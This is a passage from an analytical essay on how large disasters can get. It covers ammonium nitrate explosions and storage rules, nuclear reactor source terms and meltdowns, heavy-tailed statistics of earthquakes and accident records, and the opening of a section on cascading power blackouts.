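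The Beirut explosion killed far fewer people than were within its range. By EPA's formula, a blast equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT produces an overpressure of 1 psi at 1,700 metres. About half the area within that distance is sea, and at Beirut's density of roughly 20,000 people per square kilometre, around 90,000 people live in the other half. The explosion destroyed three neighbourhoods, Smithsonian Magazine reports, but the number of deaths was equal to about one in 400 of those residents. At Flixborough, where almost everyone on site was close to the reactors, the explosion killed more than one in three of the people there.

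At West, the formula puts the 1 psi line about 340 metres from the depot. An apartment complex, a school and a nursing home stood within about 200 metres, and The Texas Tribune (2016) lists all three among the buildings destroyed or severely damaged. The town had grown towards the depot without knowing that the stock could explode, according to The Synergist (2016). The stock exploded shortly before eight in the evening, when the school was empty, and the same quantity could have killed many more people on a weekday morning.

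Fires preceded the explosions at Texas City, West, Tianjin and Beirut. A fire gives people time to leave, but it also attracts firefighters and onlookers. Twelve of the 15 people killed at West were emergency responders, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). The volunteer firefighters did not know that the ammonium nitrate could explode. If they had known and kept away, the toll might have been as low as three. At Texas City the burning ship drew a crowd to the dock, and the explosion killed all but one member of the city's fire department. Firefighters made up 104 of the 173 dead and missing at Tianjin. At Oppau and Toulouse no fire came first, so nobody had a reason to leave or to approach.

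Two other ship explosions in 1947 come closest to a controlled comparison. About 16 hours after the *Grandcamp* exploded, a second ship carrying about 870 tonnes of ammonium nitrate blew up in the same port. Most people had left the docks by then, and the second explosion killed at least two, or about 0.002 deaths per tonne. That is less than a hundredth of the figure for the disaster as a whole. Three months later, the *Ocean Liberty* caught fire at Brest, in France, with about 3,000 tonnes of ammonium nitrate on board, nearly 50% more than the *Grandcamp* carried. Tugs pulled it away from the docks before it exploded, and fewer than 40 people died.

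The amount of ammonium nitrate stored limited the energy of each explosion, and therefore how far away it could do damage. The number of deaths depended on how many people were within that distance, which could change by a factor of a hundred in a day. The tonnage therefore gives a usable upper limit on the blast but predicts deaths poorly.

### Storage rules after Beirut

The Beirut explosion led some governments to check their own ports. Within days, Indian officials moved about 700 tonnes of seized ammonium nitrate out of a depot near Chennai. In 2021 India amended its rules so that importers may bring in only bagged ammonium nitrate and must move it to a store at least 500 metres outside the port area.

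A fixed distance protects people only if the stock is small enough. By EPA's formula, with a yield of 0.4, the blast pressure from about 64 tonnes falls to 1 psi at 500 metres. Beirut's warehouse held more than 40 times that. The European Union already had quantity thresholds, and under Seveso III a site with Beirut's stock of explosive-grade material would have been in the upper tier. The International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, publishes guidance on dangerous cargoes in ports, but it is advisory.

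The US EPA does not include ammonium nitrate on its list of substances that require a worst-case calculation. The Chemical Safety Board recommended adding it after the West explosion. EPA asked for comments on this in 2022 but left it out of its final 2024 rule. About 1,300 American sites store the fertiliser grade, and The Synergist reports that 83 percent of them are within a quarter of a mile of a home. The Texas Tribune gives that percentage only for 40 sites in Texas, but adds that other states are similar. At a yield of 0.4, an explosion of 33 tonnes would produce an overpressure of 1 psi a quarter of a mile away.

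## Reactor cores and the maximum credible accident

The operator of a nuclear reactor can calculate its radioactive inventory from the reactor's power and running time. This makes the inventory much easier to establish than the amount of ammonium nitrate left in the Beirut warehouse when it exploded, which nobody knows for certain. Since the 1950s, nuclear regulators have found it harder to determine how much of a reactor's inventory could escape.

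### What a core holds

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium and plutonium atoms, and many of the fragments are radioactive. Each megawatt of heat takes about 3.1 × 10^16 fissions a second. The activity of a given isotope in the core is roughly:

A = 3.1 × 10^16 × P × y × (1 − e^(−λt))

A is the activity in becquerels, or decays per second. P is the thermal power in megawatts, y is the share of fissions that produce the isotope, and t is the running time. λ is the isotope's decay constant, which equals 0.693 divided by its half-life. The term in brackets starts at 0 and approaches 1 as the rate of decay approaches the rate of production.

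Iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, has a half-life of eight days, so the amount in a reactor levels off within about two months and then depends only on the reactor's power. Caesium-137, which can contaminate land for decades, has a half-life of 30 years, so the amount keeps growing for as long as the fuel stays in the reactor and depends on power multiplied by time.

The formula agrees fairly well with detailed calculations. For the Surry plant in Virginia, with a thermal power of 2,546 megawatts, it gives about 2,400 petabecquerels (PBq, or 10^15 becquerels) of iodine-131, and 330 PBq of caesium-137 after three years. *Bounding Radionuclide Release Estimates for a Hypothetical Power Reactor Accident* (Wagner and Leute, 2022), a Sandia National Laboratories study, uses 2,780 and 305 PBq.

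Shutting down a reactor stops fission, but the fission fragments keep decaying. Just after shutdown they give off heat equal to about 6 percent of the reactor's full power, falling to about 1 percent after an hour and half a percent after a day. In a 3,000-megawatt reactor, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about 500 tonnes of water a day. Operators cannot switch this heat off, and if the cooling fails, it can melt the fuel. The core therefore supplies the heat for its own release, unlike a tank of chlorine, which needs a hole or an outside fire before it releases anything.

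### From WASH-740 to the exclusion distance

In 1957, while Congress was considering how to insure nuclear plants, the US Atomic Energy Commission had Brookhaven National Laboratory estimate the consequences of a very large accident. Brookhaven's report, known as WASH-740, assumed a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts about 30 miles from a large city. In the worst case, there was no containment and half the fission products in the core escaped into the air. Brookhaven estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

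If regulators had chosen sites on that basis, they could hardly have allowed a large reactor near a city. They instead adopted the "maximum credible accident", the accident with the worst consequences for the public among those that experts considered believable. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria*, most commenters on a first proposal in 1959 opposed a regulation because it would set partly arbitrary limits with little experimental data behind them. After complaints that a worked example made a later draft too rigid, the Commission moved the example into a separate technical document.

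That document was TID-14844, by DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962), in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*. It sets the source term, meaning the amount, kind and timing of the radioactive release, by assumption. The core melts and sends fixed shares of its contents into the containment, the sealed building around the reactor:

- 100 percent of the noble gases, xenon and krypton
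- 50 percent of the halogens, chiefly iodine
- 1 percent of the solids, which include caesium, strontium and plutonium

Half of the released iodine quickly settles on surfaces, leaving a quarter of the core's iodine in the air. *Accident Source Terms for Light-Water Nuclear Power Plants* (Soffer, Burson and colleagues, 1995) traces the fractions largely to experiments in the late 1950s that heated pellets of used fuel.

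The calculation then assumes that the containment stays intact but leaks at the highest permitted rate, typically 0.1 percent of its contents a day. In two hours, about 0.002 percent of the core's iodine escapes. The exclusion distance is the radius at which a person standing outside for those two hours would receive a dose of 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. The Atomic Energy Commission considered these benchmark doses conservative. Twenty-five rem is about a century of average natural background radiation. The operator must control all the land within the exclusion distance, and normally nobody may live there.

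A Commission memorandum, *Proposed Part 100, Appendix "A", Last Table* (1961), reduces the draft rule's exclusion distances to a formula, where r is the distance in miles and P is the thermal power in megawatts:

r = 0.00535 × P^(2/3)

For a reactor of 3,000 megawatts, this gives 1.1 miles. The exponent fits a plume in very stable air, where the concentration falls with distance to the power 1.5. A reactor eight times as powerful needs an exclusion distance four times as long and an area sixteen times as large. Replacing one large reactor with eight small ones on separate sites would therefore halve the total exclusion area, whereas splitting up a tank of propane in the same way doubles the area at risk. (The formula does not apply below 300 megawatts.)

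### Replacing the 1962 fractions

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, but far less iodine escaped than licensing calculations had predicted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor licensing, began a large research programme to find out why. The programme led to NUREG-1465, a 1995 report by Soffer and colleagues.

NUREG-1465 replaces the instant release with a sequence of four releases. Gas leaks from the gap between the fuel pellets and their metal tubes, then the fuel melts inside the reactor vessel, and then the molten fuel breaks through the vessel and reacts with the concrete below. Some material that had settled inside the cooling system also evaporates again. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, the four releases together put 75 percent of the iodine and caesium into the containment.

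NUREG-1465 (1995) gives a caesium release 75 times the figure in TID-14844 (1962), so the earlier report did not set an upper limit on what could leave the fuel. NUREG-1465 does not set one either, because Soffer and colleagues chose values representative of a meltdown at low pressure, and some of the accidents they examined released more.

But a larger release into the containment does not always mean a larger dose outside it. The NRC's guides for applying TID-14844 assumed that 95 percent of the iodine was a gas, whereas NUREG-1465 treats at least 95 percent as caesium iodide, a solid that forms fine particles, which settle or are washed out by water sprays. When the NRC compared the two approaches at three representative plants, the older approach generally gave higher doses.

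NUREG-1465 also divides the radioactive elements into eight chemical groups, because some do more harm than others. *Accident Source Terms for Light-Water Nuclear Power Plants Using High-Burnup or MOX* (Powers, Leonard and colleagues, 2011) reproduces a comparison in which releasing a given share of the core's plutonium causes three times as many later cancers as releasing the same share of its caesium. Plutonium matters less in most meltdowns because very little of it evaporates.

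Regulatory Guide 1.183, which the NRC first issued in 2000, explains how plants can use the newer source terms. Revision 1 followed in October 2023. The NRC published a draft of Revision 2, *Alternative Radiological Source Terms for Evaluating Design-Basis Accidents at Nuclear Power Reactors*, in July 2026 to cover more highly enriched fuel that stays in the reactor longer. For a pressurised-water reactor, the draft assumes that 59 percent of the iodine and 50 percent of the caesium enter the containment's air before the vessel fails. For a boiling-water reactor, it assumes that only 6 percent of the iodine enters the air and about 65 percent enters the suppression pool, a large body of water that traps particles. The operator has to assume full licensed power, plus a margin for measurement error, and can't assume a smaller radioactive inventory on the grounds that the fuel is new. EPA's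 chemical rule is more lenient, since it lets a facility count a tank as half full if the operating manual limits it to that level.

### Farmer's objection

All these licensing calculations assume that the containment works. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, challenged the reasoning behind such assumptions in *Siting Criteria: A New Approach*, arguing that there is no logical line between credible and incredible accidents. An "incredible" accident is often several ordinary failures that happen together, and anyone who rules it out is judging its probability without stating a number.

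Farmer proposed considering the whole range of accidents and setting a maximum frequency for each size of release. On his graph, the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the size of the release raised to the power 1.5, so a release ten times as large has to be about thirty times rarer. The permitted frequency never reaches zero, so no release is too large to consider.

The accident at Three Mile Island supports his argument. According to Wagner and Leute, the plant's licensing analysis left it out because it involved several equipment failures and operator errors. NRC risk studies from 1975 onwards did include accidents in which the containment fails, and Soffer and colleagues acknowledge that the worst of these can be far more harmful than the licensing accident.

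The case for a fixed accident is that a regulator can check whether a plant passes. Two engineers who start with the same power and leak rate should get the same dose, and an inspector can pressurise a containment and measure how much it leaks. Inspection can't confirm that an accident happens once in a million years, and a few decades of nuclear losses are too short a record to confirm it either. The NRC describes its licensing accidents as surrogates for testing safety equipment, not as events it expects. It now lets applicants use probabilities to decide which range of accidents to consider, but they can't exclude an accident on probability alone.

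The reply justifies using a fixed accident to test a plant's design, but it does not show that a worse accident is impossible. A forecaster who treated the "maximum credible accident" as the worst possible one would be assuming that containment never fails.

### A bound without a working containment

Wagner and Leute's study for Sandia assumes a "maximum credible" case in which the containment has already failed, the cooling system is leaking, the site has no power, and nothing the operators try works. They follow the release for 30 days in seven types of reactor, several of them Soviet designs. They do not work out what could cause such damage, and they question whether anything could break a reinforced containment without also wrecking the reactor.

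For a pressurised-water reactor, an estimated 54 percent of the iodine and 28 percent of the caesium reach the environment. If the containment is intact at first and fails slowly, only about 1 percent of the iodine and 2 percent of the caesium have escaped after a week, because most of the particles settle inside the building. Under TID-14844's assumptions, even 30 days of leakage would release at most 0.75 percent of the iodine. Iodine releases from accidents described as "credible" therefore differ by a factor of about 70, depending almost entirely on whether the containment works.

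Some of Wagner and Leute's inputs are rough. They assume that a broken containment still holds back 10 percent of the material, a figure taken from a study of a different kind of building, and they recommend further work on it. For the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, they use the upper estimates from the accident there.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The table compares these assumptions with estimates for the two worst reactor accidents. Each figure is a percentage of the core's stock. The first three rows give the release into the containment, and the others give the release into the environment.

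| Case | Noble gases | Iodine | Caesium | Barium and strontium | Plutonium and cerium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TID-14844, 1962 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NUREG-1465, pressurised-water reactor, 1995 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Draft Revision 2, pressurised-water reactor, 2026 | 96 | 59 | 50 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Sandia, pressurised-water reactor, failed containment, 2022 | 97 | 54 | 28 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
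| Chernobyl, 1986 | 100 | 50–60 | 33–43 | 4–6 | 3.5 |
| Fukushima, 2011, three reactors | most | about 2 | about 0.8 | – | – |

At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, a power surge blew the core apart. The reactor had no strong containment, and its graphite burned for days. The explosion threw out fragments of fuel, which carried plutonium and other elements that heat alone would hardly have released. The share of the core's plutonium that escaped was about six times the share that NUREG-1465 assumes would reach even the inside of a containment. NUREG-1465 covers only water-cooled reactors without graphite, so Chernobyl does not refute it. But as at Bhopal, the release took a route that the standard calculation left out.

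Wagner and Leute report the Fukushima release only in becquerels. The table's percentages for Fukushima therefore use a stock estimated by scaling up Surry's to the three damaged reactors' combined thermal power of about 6,100 megawatts, which gives roughly 6,700 PBq of iodine-131 and 740 PBq of caesium-137. Japan's nuclear regulator estimated that 130 PBq of the iodine and 6.1 PBq of the caesium escaped. The UN's scientific committee on radiation later gave ranges with upper ends of 500 and 20 PBq, which would raise the shares to about 7 and 3 percent.

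Under TID-14844's assumptions for the licensing accident, thirty days of leakage would release about 0.03 percent of the core's caesium. Even by the lower estimate, Fukushima released more than twenty times that share. Of the three best-known meltdowns, only Three Mile Island stayed within the licensing assumptions.

WASH-740 assumed the release of half the core's fission products, a larger share than Chernobyl released, and estimated far more early deaths than Chernobyl caused. The Chernobyl reactor had more than six times the power of Brookhaven's hypothetical reactor, but about 30 people died in the explosion and from radiation sickness in the following months, all of them plant workers or emergency crews. The heat carried much of the plume high into the air, and the authorities evacuated the nearest town the next day. Estimates of later cancer deaths range from about 4,000 to tens of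 thousands and remain in dispute.

### Several reactors and their fuel pools

US siting rules apply to each reactor on a site separately if an accident at one would not start an accident at another. At Fukushima, one tsunami cut off the cooling at three reactors. This is a common-mode failure, in which several units fail at once from a shared cause, and a rule based only on whether one accident can trigger another may not account for it. Nearly every site that Wagner and Leute list has more than one reactor, and Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine has six.

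Each reactor also has a pool of water for its spent fuel. Wagner and Leute assume that a pool holds three cores' worth, and the one at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania holds about 3.7. The pool is usually the largest stock of long-lived radioactivity at a plant, and it may have only an ordinary industrial building around it. If the water drains or boils away, the fuel can overheat. An NRC study of one pool found that between 0.6 and 42 percent of the caesium could escape, depending mainly on whether burning hydrogen broke open the building and let in air to feed the reaction.

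These figures give a rough ceiling for caesium-137 at a whole site. A reactor of 3,000 megawatts holds about 360 PBq. Under Sandia's assumptions for a failed containment, it would release about 100 PBq, somewhat more than the 85 PBq from Chernobyl. Its pool would release another 410 PBq. If six such reactors and their pools all failed, the total would be about 3,000 PBq, or 36 times the Chernobyl release. Wagner and Leute add releases in the same way but do not estimate how likely such combinations are. At Fukushima, the fuel in the pools stayed under water.

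A pool accident would usually be slower than a reactor accident. Without a leak, the water takes more than a week to boil down to the fuel, though a moderate leak could expose it in a few hours. Most of the iodine-131 has also decayed by then. Operators can reduce the stock by moving fuel that has cooled for about five years into dry casks. Air can cool these casks, and Wagner and Leute do not expect them to release much in an accident. Most plants wait until the pool is nearly full, which puts off the cost of the casks. Kletz had criticised chemical companies for keeping large stocks out of a similar habit.

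### Smaller cores

A small reactor limits the severity of the worst possible accident because it never builds up a large stock of radioactive material. Nosek (2023), in *MACCS Consequence Analysis Demonstration Calculations for an Example Heat Pipe Reactor*, modelled an accident at a design derived from a 5-megawatt (thermal) reactor. Sealed pipes carry heat out of its core without pumps. Two of the three accidents considered caused no fuel damage, and the third produced a release only when the modellers assumed that the automatic shutdown failed. Nosek presents the results as a test of the software rather than as realistic doses.

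The limit on the stock does not depend on that model. A 5-megawatt core with as much caesium per megawatt as Surry's would hold about 0.6 PBq. If all of it escaped, the release would be less than 1 percent of Chernobyl's and about a tenth of the Japanese regulator's estimate for Fukushima. A core that ran three times as long without refuelling would hold nearly three times as much, which is still small. A day after shutdown, the fuel would give off about 25 kilowatts of heat, roughly as much as ten electric kettles. This ceiling assumes that everything escapes, so it does not depend on anyone's judgment of whether a containment failure is credible.

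Matching the heat of one large reactor would take 600 of these small reactors, which together would hold about the same amount of radioactive material. The worst single accident stays small only if they fail separately. Many reactors on one site would be exposed to the same flood or earthquake, and a flaw in a shared design could affect them wherever they were. There is also less experience with new designs, and a draft of the Atomic Energy Commission's original siting rule would have put novel, unproven reactors on more isolated sites.

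## Whether accident records can show a maximum size

Analysts can calculate the maximum size of an accident at a 5-megawatt reactor from what its core holds. For some hazards, nobody can do such a calculation, and the only evidence is a record of past accidents and their sizes. These records rarely reveal the maximum, because only the very largest events could show where it is, and most records contain a handful of them at best.

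### Three curves for the largest events

Statisticians describe the sizes in a record with a survival function, S(x), which is the chance that an event is larger than x. If the smallest event counted has size 1, the three main candidates are:

- plain power law: S(x) = x^(−α)
- truncated power law: S(x) = (x^(−α) − h^(−α)) / (1 − h^(−α)), for x up to h
- tapered power law: S(x) = x^(−α) × e^(−(x − 1)/θ)

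In all three, α is the tail exponent, and h is the truncated law's fixed maximum. The tapered law has no maximum. Its extra term stays close to 1 while x is much smaller than θ and then shrinks exponentially, so an event several times larger than θ is possible but extremely rare.

The table gives the chance of exceeding each size when α is 0.7 and both h and θ are 1,000.

| Size | Plain | Truncated | Tapered |
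|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0% | 19.3% | 19.8% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 0 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.16% | 0 | 1 in 14 million |

The curves are almost the same up to size 100, and under a plain power law, 96 percent of events fall in that range. The curves separate clearly only around size 1,000, and a record of 99 events from a plain power law would contain, on average, less than one event above that size.

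### Fitting and comparing the curves

Statisticians usually fit a curve by choosing the parameters that make the observed sizes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For a plain power law with a minimum size of 1, the estimate of α is the number of events divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of their sizes.

For a truncated power law, the best-fitting maximum is always the largest event in the record, as Corral and Serra (2019) point out in *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution*. A higher maximum spreads some of the probability over sizes that never occurred, which leaves less for the sizes that did. Anyone who relied on this estimate would have to raise it each time a larger disaster occurred.

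A tapered power law has one more parameter than a plain one, so it always fits at least as well. The likelihood-ratio test checks whether it fits better by more than luck would explain. The statistician divides the probability of the data under the tapered law by their probability under the plain one, takes the natural logarithm and doubles it. If the result is above 3.84, a plain power law would produce an improvement this large less than 5 percent of the time. The standard theory behind that threshold does not strictly cover this case, because a tapered law becomes a plain one only when θ is infinite. Serra and Corral (2015), in *Deviation from power law of the global seismic moment distribution*, therefore simulated 10,000 records from a plain power law and found about the same threshold.

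### Earthquakes

Earthquakes are a good test because their sizes cannot physically follow a plain power law at every size. Seismologists measure size by seismic moment, which is the area of the fault that slips multiplied by the slip distance and the stiffness of the rock. The tail exponent for seismic moment is between about 0.6 and 0.7. A plain power law with an exponent that low has an infinite average, which would require an infinite supply of energy. Faults are also finite. According to *Distribution of Maximum Earthquake Magnitudes in Future Time Intervals* (2009), the largest possible earthquake in a region may reflect the region's largest set of geological structures that can support one.

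The physics also gives some reason to expect a gradual taper instead of a sharp cut-off. If each part of a rupture sets off, on average, slightly less than one further part, most ruptures stop early, a few run on for a long way, and their sizes follow a power law with an exponential tail. Serra and Corral use this argument to support the truncated gamma, a close relative of the tapered law that applies the exponential term to the probability of each size rather than to the probability of exceeding it. Seismologists convert θ into a "corner magnitude". *New Approach to the Characterization of Mmax* stresses that the corner is not an absolute maximum, since larger earthquakes remain possible but become exponentially less likely.

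The data support the taper much less firmly than the physics does. Serra and Corral used 6,150 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 5.75, recorded between 1977 and 2013. Their test rejected the plain power law in favour of the taper for periods that started in 1977 and ended at any point from 1980 until just before the great Sumatra earthquake of December 2004, but it no longer did so once they included Sumatra. The truncated gamma kept its advantage until the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, then narrowly lost it.

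More than a quarter of a century of worldwide data had seemed to show a limit on earthquake size, until one event removed the evidence. The early part of the record was unusually quiet, with no earthquake above magnitude 8.5 from 1977 to 1999, whereas there were seven at that level between 1950 and 1965. *General theory of the modified Gutenberg-Richter law for large seismic moments* likewise explains that until a great earthquake occurs, the sizes can look truncated even if the real cut-off, if there is one, is much higher.

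Corral and Serra found that corner magnitudes from 8.6 to 10.2 were all compatible with the record up to 2012. Magnitude is logarithmic, so the top of that range has about 250 times the seismic moment of the bottom. The largest earthquake in their catalogue was Tohoku, at 9.1, and a truncated fit would set the maximum at that magnitude. But the 1960 earthquake in Chile, which occurred before the catalogue begins, reached 9.5, with about four times the seismic moment of Tohoku.

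The seismologist Zöller estimated that locating a taper could take 200,000 years of data. Corral and Serra reject this figure because the calculation added thousands of years of earthquakes while assuming that the largest one would stay the same. They calculate that if the true maximum is magnitude 9.5 and the truncated law is right, estimates of the maximum should fall within a range of 0.4 magnitudes by about 2042 and 0.2 by about 2147. These shorter timescales depend on more than 200 new earthquakes above the threshold every year, and no list of industrial disasters grows nearly that fast.

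### The assumed ceiling sets the average

When α is below 1, the average size depends mainly on the maximum. For a truncated power law with a minimum size of 1, the average is:

mean = α/(1 − α) × (h^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − h^(−α))

With α at 0.7, the average is about 16 if the maximum is 1,000, 145 if it is a million, and about 1,170 if it is a billion. Each thousandfold rise in the maximum multiplies the average by eight or nine. The median stays at about 2.7 in all three cases, so a forecaster can't use typical events to work out which maximum is right.

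A record of 99 events with none above 1,000 is weak evidence that something prevents larger ones. Under a power law with no maximum, the chance that a single event is no larger than 1,000 is 1 − 1,000^(−0.7), or about 0.992. The chance that all 99 events are that small is the unrounded figure to the power 99, or about 45 percent. With a maximum of a million, it is about 46 percent. With a maximum of 1,000, it is 100 percent, so such a record is only about 2.2 times as likely with that maximum as with none.

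Bringing the 45 percent down to 5 percent would take about 375 events, all below 1,000. The same test for a ceiling at a million would take about 47,000 events. A forecaster who averages a short record, whether for chemical plants or for AI, has therefore assumed a ceiling without evidence for it.

### Ninety-nine nuclear events

Nuclear accidents provide a real record of this length. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) uses a database of 99 events between 1952 and 2009, which the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool compiled from archives and press reports. Each event killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. The losses followed a power law with a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 and no visible cut-off.

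They compared this with the losses that safety engineers had predicted. In a probabilistic safety assessment, engineers map the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each is. The predicted curve, from American work in the 1970s, falls quickly above $1 billion. In the database, events above $1 billion were about a hundred times more frequent than predicted.

Part of this gap may exist because the database and the assessments count different things. The database includes lost production and property damage, including damage to the plant itself, whereas the assessments that estimate consequences focus on harm to the public and the environment. The database also covers many kinds of nuclear facility, while an assessment usually covers a single reactor. Sornette and colleagues warn that the database is not reliable enough to support policy recommendations.

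Counting accidents avoids the problem of money. The most pessimistic estimate they cite for modern water-cooled reactors implies about 0.1 large radioactive releases over the history of nuclear power. They count two, or four if Fukushima's three reactors are counted separately, but one of these was at Chernobyl, which had a different type of reactor. Excluding Chernobyl leaves one disaster, Fukushima, against an expected 0.1, which could be bad luck.

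To explain the heavy tail, Sornette and colleagues propose a model of cascading failures. An accident starts with a small amount of damage. With probability β it goes on to another stage, and each stage adds Λ times as much damage as the one before. If Λ is above 1, the damage grows exponentially with the number of stages while the chance of getting that far shrinks exponentially. Reaching size x takes about ln x / ln Λ stages, and the chance of getting through that many is β^(ln x / ln Λ). This is a power law with the exponent:

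α = |ln β| / ln Λ

Fitting the model to the safety assessments gave a β of 0.90 and a Λ of 1.05, which makes α about 2.2. Fitting it to the recorded losses gave 0.95 and 1.10, which makes α about 0.54. A tenfold larger loss is about 140 times rarer under the first fit but only 3.5 times rarer under the second. Small errors in judging how often one failure leads to another can therefore produce huge errors in estimating the worst accidents. The fit to recorded losses is just as sensitive. Its α of 0.54 is below the 0.7 measured directly, but lowering β from 0.95 to 0.935 would remove the difference.

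If Λ is below 1, each stage adds less damage than the last, and the total has a ceiling. At 0.9, the damage cannot exceed nine times the initial amount. A fire that uses up its fuel behaves roughly like this. If Λ stays above 1 at every stage, the model has no maximum because nothing in it runs out. The model is one possible explanation of the heavy tail, but it is not evidence that accident size is unlimited.

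*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) later extended the database to 174 events. It found an exponent of 0.5 to 0.6 for losses above $20 million since 1980. The median loss was larger before 1980, at $283 million against $77 million afterwards, but the tail was much thinner. The earlier study had found no significant change over time. Fukushima accounts for about 60 percent of all the damage since 1946 in the new database.

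Wheatley and colleagues see no sign that losses have reached a maximum, but a short record is weak evidence for or against one. Their estimate of the average yearly loss depends on the maximum they assume. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, the estimate is about $1.5 billion. If the maximum is ten times higher, they put it at about $5.5 billion, although their formula, with an exponent of 0.55, gives closer to $4 billion.

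None of these exponents can be applied directly to deaths. The meltdown at Three Mile Island, for example, destroyed an expensive reactor but killed nobody. The results in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) imply a tail exponent of about 0.8 for deaths in "miscellaneous accidents" that killed more than 100 people. That category excludes industrial and transport accidents, which the disaster database lists separately. Deaths in accidents can evidently have a heavy tail too, but Chatterjee and Chakrabarti did not test whether a curve with a ceiling would fit better.

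### When the maximum is known but remote

Sometimes a maximum is certain but far above anything on record. A war cannot kill more people than are alive, for example, yet the death tolls of past wars look like a power law with an infinite average. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a way to calculate a finite average in such cases. They convert each size y into a new number z:

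z = L − H × ln((H − y) / (H − L))

L is the smallest size counted and H is the known maximum. The conversion hardly changes the values of ordinary events but greatly increases those near H. When L is tiny, a war that kills 1 percent of the world's population keeps almost the same value, while one that kills 50 percent gets a value of 69 percent and one that kills 99 percent gets 460 percent. As y approaches H, z grows without limit, so Taleb and Cirillo fit a power law to z and then convert the result back to y. They call the resulting average the "shadow mean" because it isn't directly visible in the data.

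Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied the method to 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, with death tolls scaled to the 2015 world population. The tail exponent was about 0.63. Among conflicts with more than 145,000 scaled deaths, the recorded average was 17.7 million and the shadow mean was 36.9 million. Raising the maximum from 7.2 billion people to 9 billion increased the shadow mean only to 40.4 million, so it depends little on the exact population.

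The shape of the curve just below the maximum matters more. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, objects that the data don't support the logarithm in the formula, and that countless other conversions would leave ordinary events unchanged but give different averages. Corral's example is Cirillo and Taleb's later study, which applied the method to 72 historical epidemics. The conversion moves all the probability that a plain power law would put above the world's population to just below it. With an exponent of 0.62 and a population of 8 billion, about one in 700 epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people would kill over 63 percent of humanity. These hypothetical epidemics add at least 7 million deaths to the average.

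Corral calculated the average for epidemics above 200,000 deaths under several assumptions:

| Assumption | Average deaths, in millions |
|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's conversion | 26.5 |
| Three variants of the conversion | 3.9 to 20.7 |
| Power law truncated at 8 billion | 18.3 |
| Truncated gamma, θ from 80 million to 16 billion | 2.7 to 21.4 |
| Recorded average | 14.0 |

Taleb and Cirillo argued that a sharp truncation would give a higher average than their method. The table shows a lower average, and the formula for the truncated mean also gives about 18 million, so Corral seems to be right here. Some of the averages are below the recorded one, so the record may not understate the danger. More data of the same kind would not soon settle the matter, because the curves with a limit at the world's population start to differ only above about a billion deaths, and a set of 72 epidemics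 has about a 1 percent chance of including one that large.

Corral's alternative comes from statistical physics, where the size of a system limits how large an event inside it can grow. The cut-off may be smaller than the whole population, because an epidemic may die out long before it reaches everyone. Researchers could estimate how the cut-off grows with area by comparing deaths in areas of different sizes, but historical epidemic records lack the locations this would require. Corral admits that the curves in the table are also arbitrary, and recommends judging the risk by measures other than the average.

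### Ceilings from outside the record

Physical knowledge can show the maximum size of an accident even though a list of past accidents cannot. The process at Flixborough held 145 tonnes of cyclohexane, and that amount would have limited a release from the process even if no chemical plant had ever exploded before. Across an industry, the largest possible release from a single site depends on the site with the largest stock, which may never have had an accident. For stored ammonium nitrate, the largest possible explosion therefore depends on the size of the largest store rather than the largest past explosion.

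A maximum size has to be in the same unit as the forecast it limits. A reactor's core limits how much radioactivity can escape, but the cost of an accident also depends on what is nearby. Wheatley and colleagues point out that New York and Zurich both have nuclear plants fairly close by, and that making either city uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars.

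## Power blackouts that spread through interconnected grids

When a power line touches a tree, the fault releases very little energy, but it can start a blackout that cuts off 50 million people. A chemical accident draws on the hazardous material stored where it begins, whereas a blackout grows because each failure moves load onto equipment that was working normally. The hazard at the starting point is therefore almost useless for predicting how large a blackout can become.

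### How one failure causes the next

Electricity flows along every available path between power stations and customers. When a line disconnects, or "trips", its flow shifts at once to the remaining lines. If one of them now carries too much, it may heat up and sag into a tree, or its protective equipment may disconnect it, and the load shifts again.

Protective equipment can speed up a blackout's spread. Many lines have a relay that opens the line when the ratio of voltage to current is low, because a short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current. But a bad overload has the same effect. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the final report on the North American blackout of 2003, found that a major line in Ohio tripped this way just before 4:06 pm, although it had no short circuit and the relay worked as designed.

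Lines in the area had been failing for an hour by then, and the grid had settled after each loss. About three minutes later two more lines tripped, and the flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumped from 200 to 2,300 megawatts (MW). By 4:13 pm more than 500 generating units had shut down. The Task Force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade once it has started, though automatic equipment sometimes can. Its modelling suggested that automatically cutting off some customers in northeast Ohio might have prevented the later overloads.

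In the last stage, supply and demand usually fall out of balance. Generators on an alternating-current (AC) grid turn in step, and they slow down together when customers draw more power than the generators supply. If a region breaks away with too little generation, its frequency falls. Protective equipment then disconnects generators to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse. Voltage can also collapse or rise too high, and either can cause more equipment to disconnect.

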